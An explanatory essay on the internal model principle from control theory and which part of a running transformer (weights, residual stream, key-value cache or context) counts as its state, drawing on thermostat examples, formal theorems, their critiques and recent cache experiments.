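# Where a transformer's controller state resides: weights, residual stream and context

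## What are a controller's state and the parts of a transformer?

The internal model principle is a family of theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a machine or process at a desired condition. It originated in work by Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham in the 1970s. Roughly, it holds that, under stated conditions, a controller that regulates perfectly contains a dynamic model of what it regulates against. A transformer is the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. Developers now let these models operate software tools and sometimes physical equipment, where they act as controllers. Whether the principle applies to a transformer depends on the meaning of *state*, a technical term that is clear for a thermostat but much less clear for a transformer.

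### A heater in a draughty room

A thermostat set to 20 °C controls the heater in a room with a badly fitting door. The room and its heater are the *plant*, the thing being regulated. The thermostat is the *controller*, the system that regulates it. The *environment* is the source of disturbances, which are outside influences on the temperature such as wind, weather and people who leave the door open. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* also lists the number of people in the house as a disturbance.

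The controller responds to the *error*, which is the desired temperature minus the measured one. At 18 °C the error is two degrees, so the thermostat turns the heater on. As the room warms, the error shrinks, which changes what the thermostat does next. This loop is *feedback*. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook, defines it as the interaction of dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so engineers call it open-loop control.

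Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* quantifies the difference using a car's cruise control. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph on level ground, a 1 per cent slope slows the car by 5 mph. If a controller instead sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error, the same slope slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour. However, the car now runs at roughly 64.4 mph even on the flat, because this kind of controller needs some error to open the throttle at all. Likewise, a heater in the draughty room whose power is proportional to the error would shut off at exactly 20 °C, the draught would cool the room again, and the temperature would settle below the target.

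The usual fix is for the controller to also act on the sum of its past errors, which requires memory.

### State and parameter

The *state* of a system is what one must know now, together with future inputs, to determine its future outputs. MIT's *Signals and Systems* lecture slides (2010) similarly describe the state as a summary of all past inputs for prediction.

An ordinary thermostat has a very small state, just one bit. The one in Pearson's example turns the furnace off slightly above the target temperature and on again slightly below it. Between those two points, the temperature alone does not determine whether the furnace is burning, because that depends on which point the room passed last.

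A purely proportional controller has no state. Its output depends on the present input and nothing else, and MIT gives it as an example of a *memoryless* system. The controller that adds up errors has a state consisting of one number:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error at step $k$ and $x_k$ is the running total. When the error reaches zero, the total keeps its value, so the heater keeps running at the power that offsets the draught. According to FBSwiki, this "integral action" brings the steady error to zero, which the proportional term cannot do by itself. The stored total is about the simplest example of the internal model principle.

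A complete list of past errors would also be a correct choice of state, since the total can be computed from it. MIT's slides point out that every system has infinitely many possible choices of state, some more convenient than others, and they treat the smallest sufficient one as a separate matter. A handout on state space modelling from IIT Kanpur defines the state more strictly, as the *smallest* sufficient set of variables. The looser definition suits transformers better, because a transformer keeps the same information in more than one place and some of its records are far from compact.

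A *parameter* is a constant in the rule that updates the state. The textbook equation for a frictionless pendulum shows the difference:

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

The pendulum's state is its angle $\theta$ and the speed at which that angle changes. Both are necessary because a pendulum that hangs straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing. The length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$ are parameters. Predicting the motion requires them too, but they stay constant while the pendulum moves. They determine how the angle and speed change, but not where a particular pendulum is at a given moment.

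Whether a quantity is a parameter or part of the state depends on what one holds fixed. A clockmaker who shortens a pendulum's rod between runs changes a parameter. If a motor changed the rod's length during the swing, the current length would be part of the state, unless the motor's movements counted as an input.

### One token through a transformer

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The usual kind, a *decoder-only* transformer, takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the whole computation in control engineering terms. The running example is OpenAI's GPT-2-small, which is tiny by present standards but has convenient round numbers.

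The *weights* are the numbers fixed by training. They define the transformer's computation and do not change while the model runs.

Suppose the text so far is "The room is", with one token per word. The model receives the token "is" as an index into a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. It looks up that entry's *embedding*, a row of 768 numbers, and adds a second row that encodes the token's position. (Many newer models encode position inside the attention step instead.) The sum is the first value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

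GPT-2-small has 12 layers. Each makes two additions to the stream. With $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$, and leaving out a rescaling step that comes before each addition:

$$a_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = a_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(a_i)$$

The layer first applies attention, using its weights to turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update the position of "is", the layer takes the inner product of that position's query with each of the keys for "The", "room" and "is". It converts the resulting scores into positive shares that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. GPT-2-small does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, each time with vectors of 64 numbers. The layer combines the results and adds them to the stream.

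According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), attention is the only operation that introduces dependence between tokens. So if the word "room" affects what the model predicts after "is", the effect travels through keys and values. It only travels forward, because a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones.

The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, compresses the result back to 768 and adds it to the stream.

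After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "is" into 50,257 scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, say "cold", and appends it to the text. Then the process repeats with "cold" as the newest token.

A transformer therefore has two kinds of time step. A *layer step* takes the residual stream from one layer to the next within a forward pass, and a *token step* adds one token to the text. Each token step contains a full run of layer steps. Pakniyat finds that control-theoretic accounts of language models routinely conflate the two, although they run over different index sets and have quite different dynamics. Layer steps are deterministic and stop after a fixed number of layers, while token steps involve random sampling and can continue for as long as the text does.

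### What lasts and what goes

Because no position reads from later ones, the keys and values of "The", "room" and "is" stay the same when "cold" arrives. Serving software saves them in the *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them, and later tokens read them through attention. *TokenGate* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the whole input and stores the keys and values from every layer. In *decode*, it produces one token per step, reading from the cache and appending to it.

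The cache takes up a lot of memory. In GPT-2-small, each token adds a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every one of the 12 layers. That is 18,432 numbers per token, compared with 768 in a single residual vector. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 KB per token for Google's Gemma 3-4B, and more than 100 MB for a 20-turn conversation.

The *context*, which is the token sequence the model can currently attend to, also lasts from step to step. It includes the model's own past outputs and grows by one token at every step until it reaches a limit (1,024 tokens for GPT-2-small). In Pakniyat's formulation, the oldest tokens then drop out. The weights also persist, but as fixed parameters, like the length of a pendulum.

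The software ordinarily discards nearly everything else after each step, including the residual stream vectors, queries, attention shares, feed-forward activity and token probabilities. If "cold" had a 60 per cent chance and "warm" 30, and "cold" was drawn, the next step receives the token "cold" but no explicit record of the odds. The discarded values can be recomputed from the weights and the text, apart from small rounding differences, because everything up to the random draw is deterministic.

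### The agent loop

In plain text generation, a model's only new input is its own last output. Developers now use *agent* to mean a language model connected to tools, and Pakniyat describes an agent as a system that switches between two modes. In the first mode, the model generates tokens. When it emits a tool call, generation stops and the system switches to the second mode, in which something happens outside the model, such as a program running or a robot moving. The software then adds the result to the context as text, and generation resumes.

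Such an agent could replace the thermostat, with an instruction to hold the room at 20 °C. The model generates a call that sets the heater to 40 per cent. The software carries out the call, waits ten minutes, reads the thermometer and appends "18.5 degrees" to the context, which already contains the call. The model then generates its next setting from the longer context, which closes the loop as it did with the thermostat. The room and heater are still the plant, the draught still comes from the environment, and the model with its surrounding software is the controller, although Pakniyat does not use the words "plant" and "controller" for the two sides.

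A wall thermostat retains at most one bit from all the temperatures it has ever measured. The agent's context keeps every reading and setting, in order, for as long as they fit. In effect, the agent stores a list of its past inputs instead of the running total that the simpler controller kept.

Such a record also allows *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts its behaviour to information in the context while its weights stay fixed. If earlier readings show that 40 per cent barely warms this room, the model can choose 70 per cent next time.

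### Several candidates for one word

Researchers disagree about where a transformer's state is. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) distinguish a fixed memory in the weights, a working memory in the key-value cache, and an external memory of stored text, and they add that a model's written-out reasoning can serve as external working memory. But they are classifying memories, and something can last without being state, as the pendulum's length does. Pakniyat argues that the cache is an exact internal state in the control theorist's sense. Qasim and colleagues consider the cache redundant, since fixed weights compute every key and value from the residual stream, and they regard the stream as the only state that carries information. Yet ordinary serving software discards the stream after each token step. The context could also be considered the state, because the text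 and the weights are enough to rebuild both the cache and the stream.

We can't apply a theorem about a controller's state to a transformer until we specify what the state is. It could be in the weights, the residual stream, the key-value cache or the context.

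## What does the internal model principle require of a controller?

In the draughty room, the proportional heater settled below its target, while the controller that kept a running total reached it. Calculating that difference gives the simplest case of the internal model principle.

### A constant disturbance of 3

Suppose the draught alone would hold the room 3 degrees below its target. Let $u$ be the controller's effect on the error, which is negative when the heater warms the room. Then

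$$e = 3 + u$$

If a memoryless controller sets $u = -ke$, where the gain $k$ is a positive constant, then $e = 3 - ke$, which gives

$$e = \frac{3}{1+k}$$

Raising the gain from 2 to 29 reduces the error from one degree to a tenth of a degree, but no finite gain eliminates it.

An integrator, the controller with a running total, works differently:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,e(t), \qquad u(t) = -x(t)$$

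If $x$ starts at 0, the error goes 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and keeps halving, so after ten steps it is below 0.003. Meanwhile $x$ climbs towards 3, where it cancels the draught and stays.

The draught is constant, so it follows the rule $d(t+1) = d(t)$. When the error is zero, the integrator follows the same rule, $x(t+1) = x(t)$. In this sense, the integrator contains a model of the draught.

A controller with $u = -3$ built in also gets zero error, without memory, but only while the heater and the draught stay the same. If the heater loses a tenth of its power, so that $e = 3 + 0.9u$, the fixed setting leaves an error of 0.3. The integrator keeps adding until $x$ is about 3.33, which brings the error back to zero. If the draught strengthens from 3 to 5, the fixed setting is off by two degrees, while the integrator moves to a new total. Both controllers contain a number that cancels the original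 draught, but the fixed controller holds it as a parameter and the integrator holds it as state.

### The linear theorem

The classical theorem excludes the fixed setting by requiring that regulation continue after small changes. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) consider linear systems whose rules stay the same over time. The controller must keep the loop stable and bring the error to zero, even after small changes in certain parameters, such as the heater's power. Francis and Wonham proved that any such controller must use feedback of the regulated quantity and include, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated" model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets.

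The form of the model depends on the disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard cases of an integrator for a disturbance that jumps to a new constant value and an oscillator for one that oscillates at a fixed frequency. "Reduplicated" means that the controller needs a copy of the model for each quantity it regulates. If one draught disturbs both temperature and humidity, the controller needs two integrators, because a small change in the building could change the draught's effect on one without changing its effect on the other.

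The theorem requires a copy of the environment's dynamics but not of the plant's. *The Algorithmic Regulator* explains that knowledge of the plant serves a different purpose, keeping the loop stable. The integrator above contains nothing about walls or radiators, but its designer still had to know roughly how strongly the room responds, because with 2.5 instead of 0.5, each error would be 1.5 times as large as the last and opposite in sign, and the temperature would swing more and more widely.

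The converse holds too. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, state that a feedback controller that stabilises the loop achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a suitable internal model. Engineers can therefore build in the model first and then stabilise the loop around it.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that a controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if regulation is to remain perfect when parameters change. The second, which is easier to prove, assumes error feedback and perfect regulation and derives the internal model from them. The most general version of the theorem builds on the second claim.

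### When one system models another

A transformer is not linear, so the 1976 theorem does not apply to it directly. Wonham's later, abstract version needs only sets and functions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconstructed that version, stating each assumption separately.

For them a system consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and an update rule that takes the current state and input to the next state. An autonomous system has no inputs to speak of, so its state alone determines what comes next. Take two autonomous systems, $X$ with rule $\mathrm{upd}_X$ and $M$ with rule $\mathrm{upd}_M$. Then $M$ models $X$ if there is a function $\mu$ from the states of $X$ onto the states of $M$ such that, for every state $x$,

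$$\mu(\mathrm{upd}_X(x)) = \mathrm{upd}_M(\mu(x))$$

This function is the *model map*. "Onto" means that every state of $M$ stands for at least one state of $X$. The equation is the *commuting condition*. Advancing $X$ one step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then advancing $M$ one step.

A twelve-hour clock models a twenty-four-hour clock in this sense. The map sends 15 to 3. Advancing the twenty-four-hour clock from 15 to 16 and then applying the map gives 4, as does mapping 15 to 3 first and then advancing the twelve-hour clock. The model loses information, since 3 stands for both 3 and 15, but its current hour is still enough to determine its next one.

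Not every summary has this property. Suppose the map labels each hour "morning" or "afternoon". Ten and eleven o'clock are both morning, but an hour after ten it is still morning, while an hour after eleven it is afternoon. No rule that uses only the current label can always give the next one, so the labels do not model the clock, even though they are accurate at every moment.

For systems with inputs, the definition adds a map on inputs with a similar "onto" requirement. As a result, only an autonomous system can model an autonomous system. This is a problem for a controller, which by nature has inputs.

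### Four assumptions and two theorems

Under Assumption 1, the environment is autonomous, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant. Together they form a closed system, whose state is a triple of environment state, plant state and controller state. An obvious candidate for a model map takes this triple and keeps only the controller state. The assumption also restricts what can count as the environment, because nothing the controller does may influence it. For example, a tenant who opens the window whenever the heater runs too high would have to count as part of the plant.

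Assumption 2 is that the controller succeeds. From every starting state, the whole system eventually enters a set of states in which the target is met, and stays there. Baltieri and colleagues call this set the *attracting full system*, $S^*$. The theorem compares the controller and the world on these states. Taken literally, the definition excludes the integrator above, because its error keeps halving without reaching zero. With a gain of 1 instead of 0.5, the error is exactly zero after one step and the assumption holds.

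Assumption 3 removes the problem with inputs by requiring that, within $S^*$, the controller's next state depend only on its current state. Error feedback justifies this assumption, because if the controller's only outside input is the error, and the error is zero, then nothing outside is changing its state. For example, an integrator's total stays constant when $e = 0$.

Baltieri and colleagues use these three assumptions to prove Theorem II.13, which states that the controller, as it behaves once regulation is perfect, models the attracting full system. The proof relies on Assumption 3, which guarantees that advancing the whole system and then reading off the controller's state gives the same result as reading off the controller's state and then advancing it by its own rule. The full system comprises the environment, the plant and the controller itself, so the controller models more than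 the principle's name suggests.

The model can contain very little. A controller with a single state, such as the fixed setting $u = -3$, satisfies the commuting condition automatically, because everything maps to the same point. If the environment contains only a draught of exactly 3, this controller regulates perfectly, and its one state "models" a world that has only one settled state. If the environment includes draughts of every strength, the fixed setting fails Assumption 2, while the integrator satisfies it and needs a different total for each draught. So the theorem's strength depends on how varied an environment the analyst specifies. Baltieri and colleagues recall that Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction", meaning a way to specify which disturbances a controller must handle.

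The more familiar claim, that the controller models the environment, requires Assumption 4, which says that each environment state that occurs in $S^*$ corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. The environment state then determines the states of the plant and the controller, which gives a map from environment states to whole-system states. Composing this map with the one from Theorem II.13 gives a model map from environment to controller. This result is Theorem II.15, the version due to Hepburn and Wonham.

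Baltieri and colleagues find Assumption 4 "hard to motivate in practice" but do not elaborate. The assumption fails, for example, if the thermostat has a counter that records how many hours it has been running. The counter has no effect on the heating, but the same draught can now coincide with many different controller states. The assumption also fails if the target is a band of temperatures and the room can settle anywhere inside it.

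Wonham treats this condition as part of internal stability and compares the environment to an orchestra, with the controller and plant as an attentive but passive audience. The comparison is reasonable for a stable linear system, where the effects of the starting state die away and only the response to the environment remains. It fits a system with a long memory much less well. Baltieri and colleagues do not discuss language models, but an agent whose context keeps every past reading would violate Assumption 4, because two runs that began at different temperatures would still have different text in their contexts after both rooms had settled against the same draught.

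Wonham also assumes *detectability*, which Baltieri and colleagues leave out. It requires that an observer could, in principle, work out the environment's state from the sequence of controller states alone. Detectability makes the model map one-to-one. If two environment states shared a controller state, Assumption 3 would make the controller behave identically from then on, and the observer could never tell the two apart. Without detectability, Theorem II.15 still gives a model of the environment, but that model may be as coarse as a single point.

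### Noise and tolerances

Real disturbances are rarely constant. Suppose gusts push the room's error up and down by a few tenths of a degree, and the target is to stay within half a degree. The integrator keeps the error within that range, but its total keeps changing because it adds half of each new error. Its next state depends on the last gust as well as its current total, so Assumption 3 fails. Baltieri and colleagues give this kind of example, a controller that uses error feedback under noise with a margin around the target, and acknowledge that many control strategies violate the assumption.

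The theorem's conditions are a serious restriction because they exclude ordinary cases. A controller that meets them has to run on its own once it succeeds, and a deterministic system cannot follow a random one that way. Even without noise, an ordinary on-off thermostat fails Assumption 3 because it uses the temperature reading to determine when to switch.

The conclusion is also weaker when some error is tolerable. If an error of half a degree is acceptable, the memoryless controller with a gain of 29 is good enough, since it leaves an error of only 0.1 degrees, and it has no state in which to keep a model. The same issue arises in habituation, the fading of an organism's response to a repeated stimulus. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) notes that the simplest known mechanism for habituation contains no model of the train of stimulus pulses. The review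 conjectures that *perfect* rejection of the pulses would need such a model, but adds that partial rejection is sufficient for organisms and may even be better. It also reports an argument that internal models of anything more complex than a step would need unrealistically fine calibration in living systems.

The theorem alone therefore does not justify inferring an internal model from good but imperfect performance. None of this refutes the theorem, whose premises are explicit.

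### A rock that models the waves

Other critics accept the premises but dispute what the conclusion means. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so broad that it covers things nobody would call models. He works with Wonham's version, which requires that the controller be autonomous under perfect regulation and that the map from environment to controller be one-to-one.

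Thobani's first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring. The environment is the terrain under the front wheel, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The terrain's changes in height halve at every step until they fall below a threshold and stop, after which the bicycle runs level. Each ground height produces a different spring length, so the spring's states follow a rule that mirrors the terrain's. All of Wonham's conditions hold. But the spring has information about the ground only because the ground is pressing on it, and nobody could remove the spring and use it to simulate the terrain.

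One could respond by requiring that the environment not act on the controller once regulation is perfect, but Thobani's second example meets that requirement. A radioactive rock lies on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock.

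The rock's state is a pair: the time and the rock's location. The wave is high when the rock is on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time, and low otherwise. If we group the pairs by wave height, the rock alternates between two grouped states in step with the waves, with no further influence from them, so it models the waves by the theorem's criteria.

The same construction works for any object with a clock that never repeats a state and a mark that records how the environment began. The environment's rule determines its current state from its starting state and the elapsed time, so one can always group the object's states to match. But the prediction happens in the grouping, and whoever does the grouping must already know the environment's rule. Thobani argues that using the rock for prediction would require a way to recognise the grouped states without looking at the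 waves, which in general would mean storing an infinite list.

That last step is weaker in the wave example, because "is the hour even, and is the rock on the beach?" is a short, usable rule. In a more complicated environment, the rule for reading the rock would have to contain the environment's dynamics, and the objection would apply fully. Because the rock regulates nothing, it is a counterexample only to the theorem's definition of a model, and successful regulators may still tend to have models in a stronger sense. Thobani would require that the controller, or some other agent, can use the model's variables as predictions to guide its actions. The same objection applies to attempts to read models out of neural networks, which need safeguards against a decoder that does the modelling itself.

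In posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Alfred Harwood examined whether the abstract theorem could show that capable agents must contain models of the world. He concluded that it is not much help as it stands. One of his objections is that the correspondence between controller and environment is only a correlation. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy the definition, but moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other. We ordinarily expect an agent's model of the world to change when someone changes the world.

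He also points out that the theorem covers only the good states. It compares the controller and environment after regulation has succeeded and does not describe how the controller reached those states. An agent that steers the world from a bad state to a good one seems to need a model of the bad states as well.

If someone changes the draught from 3 to 5, an error appears and the integrator's total moves to 5. Its correspondence with the draught is therefore causal and repairs itself, which both objections overlook. The rock's correspondence is not causal, and a single skipped wave would end it. But this difference lies entirely in what happens *outside* the good states, where the controller does respond to its input. The abstract theorem's conclusion does not cover that behaviour, so both objections are right about the theorem. Harwood makes the related point that a controller's responsiveness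 outside the good states seems more important than its autonomy inside them.

### Models as beliefs

One reply to these criticisms is to reverse the model map. Baltieri and colleagues map each state of the model to the set of world states it could stand for, rather than mapping each world state to a model state. On the twelve-hour clock, the reading 3 maps to the set {3, 15}. They interpret this set as a belief. Someone who could see only that clock would know only that the hour was 3 or 15.

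They then prove that such beliefs always update consistently, in a simple form of *Bayesian filtering*, the standard method for tracking a hidden quantity that changes over time. Ordinary filtering assigns probabilities to states, whereas this version records only which states are possible. For example, after an hour the belief {3, 15} becomes {4, 16}. So under the theorem's assumptions, every model in the control theorist's sense is also a set of beliefs in a Bayesian sense.

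However, these beliefs are strange. Observations never affect them, because the controller runs on its own. Two different beliefs also never overlap, because each world state maps to only one model state. A person could believe at one moment that the hour was 3 or 4 and at another that it was 4 or 5, but a model of this kind could not. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control-theoretic notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. The result clarifies what the theorem establishes, but it does not answer Thobani, because his rock also gets beliefs about the waves once its states are suitably grouped.

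*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same four researchers, goes further and drops autonomy altogether. Its title comes from a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, which claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it covers only the simplest good regulators and uses "model" to mean that the regulator's state is a function of the system's state. Under that definition, in an example from Thobani, a putter fixed at 63 degrees counts as a model of where the hole is if the golf green is so sloped that every putt goes in.

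In the new version, the agent has states, an action for each state, and an update rule that takes in a sensor reading. The environment takes in the action and produces its next state and a reading. Someone specifies a *good set* of combined agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside the good set that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. An observer can then ascribe to the agent, in state $x$, the belief

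$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

that is, the set of environment states that can accompany $x$.

For example, suppose the room with the on-off thermostat has no draught, warms by half a degree per step with the heater on, and cools by half a degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 20.5 °C or more, switches it on at 19.5 °C or less, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Once the room has settled, "on" goes with 19.5 or 20 °C and "off" with 20 or 20.5 °C, so an observer can ascribe those beliefs about the temperature to the thermostat's single bit.

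When the bit is "on", the corresponding belief is that the temperature is 19.5 or 20 °C, which implies 20 or 20.5 °C after the next step. If the reading is 20.5, the thermostat switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 20.5. If the reading is 20, the thermostat stays on, and the belief is again "19.5 or 20". This is less precise than the reading allows, but the definition allows an agent to forget, provided its belief never excludes the true state. Unlike the beliefs in the earlier paper, these respond to observations, and they overlap at 20 °C.

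Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe to it, in this way, consistent beliefs under which its goal is always met. They need neither Assumption 3 nor Assumption 4, and the controller no longer has to observe the whole plant. That the combined system never leaves $R$ means that every environment state compatible with the agent's present state leads to one compatible with its next state. The belief condition restates this from the agent's side, which makes the proof easy but also limits the result.

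A theorem that applies to every good regulator also applies to trivial ones, such as the doorstop that Virgo and colleagues discuss. It has one state and achieves its goal by staying where it is. An observer can ascribe to it the unchanging belief that the world is somewhere in $R$. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and say that many systems of interest lie between the two. They give no measure of where a given system falls between them, so Thobani's worry remains, though it is now about how much a model contains rather than whether there is one. Harwood's objection about bad states largely remains too, since $R$ lies inside the good set and the definition does not require the agent to get there.

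The observer also plays a larger role here than when engineers ordinarily speak of a model inside a machine. The observer has to choose the boundary between the agent and its environment, what counts as good, and which set $R$ to use, and different choices can give different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues maintain that the choice is not arbitrary, because the dynamics determine which interpretations are consistent. Baltieri and colleagues take a similar view of the older theorem. The model map is part of the analyst's description of the two systems, and finding one does not identify a component that does the modelling.

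The model in the internal model principle is therefore a relation between two systems, each made up of states and an update rule. The integrator's 3 models the draught only together with the rule that holds the number steady while the draught is steady. To ask whether a transformer contains such a model, one has to specify the states and update rule of both the environment and the transformer. For the transformer, this means identifying which of its stored numbers an update rule changes, and whether that rule advances with each layer or with each token.

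## Which part of a running transformer counts as its state?

The weights are the easiest candidate to rule out because they stay fixed while the model runs. Systems that change their weights as they run are a separate case. The remaining candidates are the key-value cache, the text in the context and the residual stream.

### The cache

Pakniyat proves that the cache satisfies the definition. Let $X_n$ stand for all the keys and values of the first $n$ tokens, in every layer, and let $w$ be the next token to arrive. Proposition 3.2 of the paper states that there are two fixed functions, $\varphi$ and $\eta$, such that

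$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w)$$

where $z$ is the list of scores for the token that follows $w$. The old cache and the new token determine the next cache and the output exactly.

The proof relies on the attention mask. Suppose the model has processed "The room is" and then "cold" arrives. The new token adds a fourth residual stream vector. In the attention step, the mask sets the scores for "The", "room" and "is" attending to "cold" to minus infinity, so their attention weights on "cold" are exactly zero. Every other operation in the layer works on one position at a time. The first three vectors therefore leave the layer with the same values as before "cold" arrived, and the same argument applies at each layer above.

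The old entries remain valid. Each layer computes the new ones using only the vector at "cold" and the stored keys and values, without the earlier tokens or their residual vectors. The model appends the new keys and values to the cache, which gives $\varphi$, and converts the last vector into scores, which gives $\eta$.

After the software draws "cold" but before the model processes it, the cache covers only "The room is". Pakniyat treats the new token as an input, but in plain text generation the state of the whole system at that moment is the cache plus the unprocessed token, so a saved copy of the running model must include both.

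### The text

The text does the same job. Pakniyat writes its update as

$$s_{t+1} = \Pi_T(s_t \circ w_{t+1})$$

where $\circ$ appends the new token and $\Pi_T$ keeps only the last $T$ tokens. With the weights fixed, the current text determines the probabilities of the next token, and so of the next text, without reference to anything earlier. The two descriptions divide the work differently. The text has a trivial update and an expensive output, since the model has to process the whole context to get its scores. The cache has a more complicated update, but the output then costs much less.

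If the software always picks the highest-scoring token and no tool results arrive, the current text alone determines what comes next. The system is then autonomous in the sense that the internal model principle requires. Pakniyat points out that such a system has finitely many possible contexts and so must eventually repeat itself, and he attributes the familiar loops in generated text to this. Finiteness alone seems too weak an explanation, because GPT-2-small has more than $10^{4800}$ possible contexts, yet a model can get stuck after a few dozen tokens.

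The two states differ enormously in size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, according to the configuration given by Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*. For each token, the cache gains

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$$

numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about a million bits. The model's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to name a token. A context of 4,096 tokens takes up half a gigabyte as a cache and less than 9 kilobytes as a list of tokens.

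Yet the cache contains no information beyond the tokens and the weights. With the weights fixed, each text produces exactly one cache. There are at most as many ten-token caches as ten-token texts, so 170 bits are enough to identify any one of them, however many numbers it contains.

The cache saves time. Shkolnikov measured the wait for the first new token from Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop, using a 4,096-token context. The wait was 10.2 seconds when the model processed the context from scratch and 0.29 seconds when it loaded a compressed copy of the cache from disk. But a cache works properly only with the weights that produced it. *KV-LTM* (2026), a design for assistants that keep caches as long-term memory, discards a saved cache whenever the model or its tokenizer changes and rebuilds it from the text.

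All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result depends on the order in which they add. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on six small models and got identical text every time. But Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that the two methods always diverged somewhere on a set of mathematics problems, even when the model always took its top-scoring token. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and 16-bit arithmetic. When they used 32-bit arithmetic, the tokens matched.

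The two studies used different models, software and number formats. Chodavarapu and Xu also generated up to 128 tokens, which gives rounding errors more chances to decide a near-tie between two candidate tokens. Strictly speaking, a real cache therefore contains the accumulated rounding errors of one particular run, which the text does not. These errors can change the output, but they are not a record of the draught.

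### The residual stream

The residual stream is a state when steps are counted in layers, because within a forward pass the vectors at all positions determine the vectors one layer up. When steps are counted in tokens, the vector at the current position is intermediate computation. It can influence later tokens only through its cached keys and values and through the choice of the next token. The last layer adds to the stream after all the keys and values have been computed, so what it adds can influence later tokens only through the choice of the next token.

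Qasim and colleagues nevertheless call the residual stream the only state that carries information. They gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a single layer, replaced its residual vectors with those from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?". Whichever layer they used, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run. This is expected, because from that layer on the model computes the rest of the Australian run.

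Their formal definition is also narrower than the claim. It requires the vectors at every position, not just the current one, and it covers only the next output. Suppose someone saved only the vectors that enter layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, at every position. These determine the next token. But processing that token starts at layer 1 and requires the earlier positions' keys and values for layers 1 to 19, which the model computes from the unsaved vectors entering those layers. The vectors that enter layer 1 would be enough, but they are only the token embeddings, which are the text in another format.

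Chodavarapu and Xu tried the reverse experiment, copying residual vectors from the run without a cache into the run with one to see whether this would undo the divergence. In the median case it undid less than 1 per cent of it, and copying at all layers at once increased the divergence on average. They conclude that the difference lies in the cache. Because that difference consists of rounding errors, the experiment is only weak evidence about where more useful information travels, but the result is consistent with the architecture.

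### When old tokens drop out

So far the cache and the text have been interchangeable because the context has only grown, but this stops being true once something removes old tokens.

Suppose a log contains only the words "press", meaning that someone pressed a button that toggles a heater on or off, and "wait", meaning that nothing happened. The heater starts off, and after "press wait press" it is off again. If the context holds only three tokens and another "wait" arrives, the first "press" drops out, leaving "wait press wait". A model that reads this text from scratch would reasonably conclude that the heater is on, although it is still off.

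The model computed the cached entries for the second "press" while the first was still visible, so they may reflect that the second press switched the heater *off*. If the software deletes only the oldest token's entries, that information can survive. The architecture allows this, but real models may or may not store the environment's condition in such a usable form.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such traces matter. They placed two sentences in a long irrelevant text, each giving a different "magic number" for the same key. After Qwen3-8B had processed everything, they removed the first sentence and asked for the number. Recomputing the cache for the remaining text gave the right answer almost every time, at lengths from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Deleting the sentence's cache entries and keeping the others could fail completely. When erasure failed, the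 model often produced extra numbers in its answer, which suggests that the deleted value was still available. Misplaced positions are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had corrected the positions of the remaining cached keys.

The traces were also widespread. Recomputing 15 per cent of the later entries did not reliably fix the problem, whether those entries came straight after the deleted sentence or at the end of the text.

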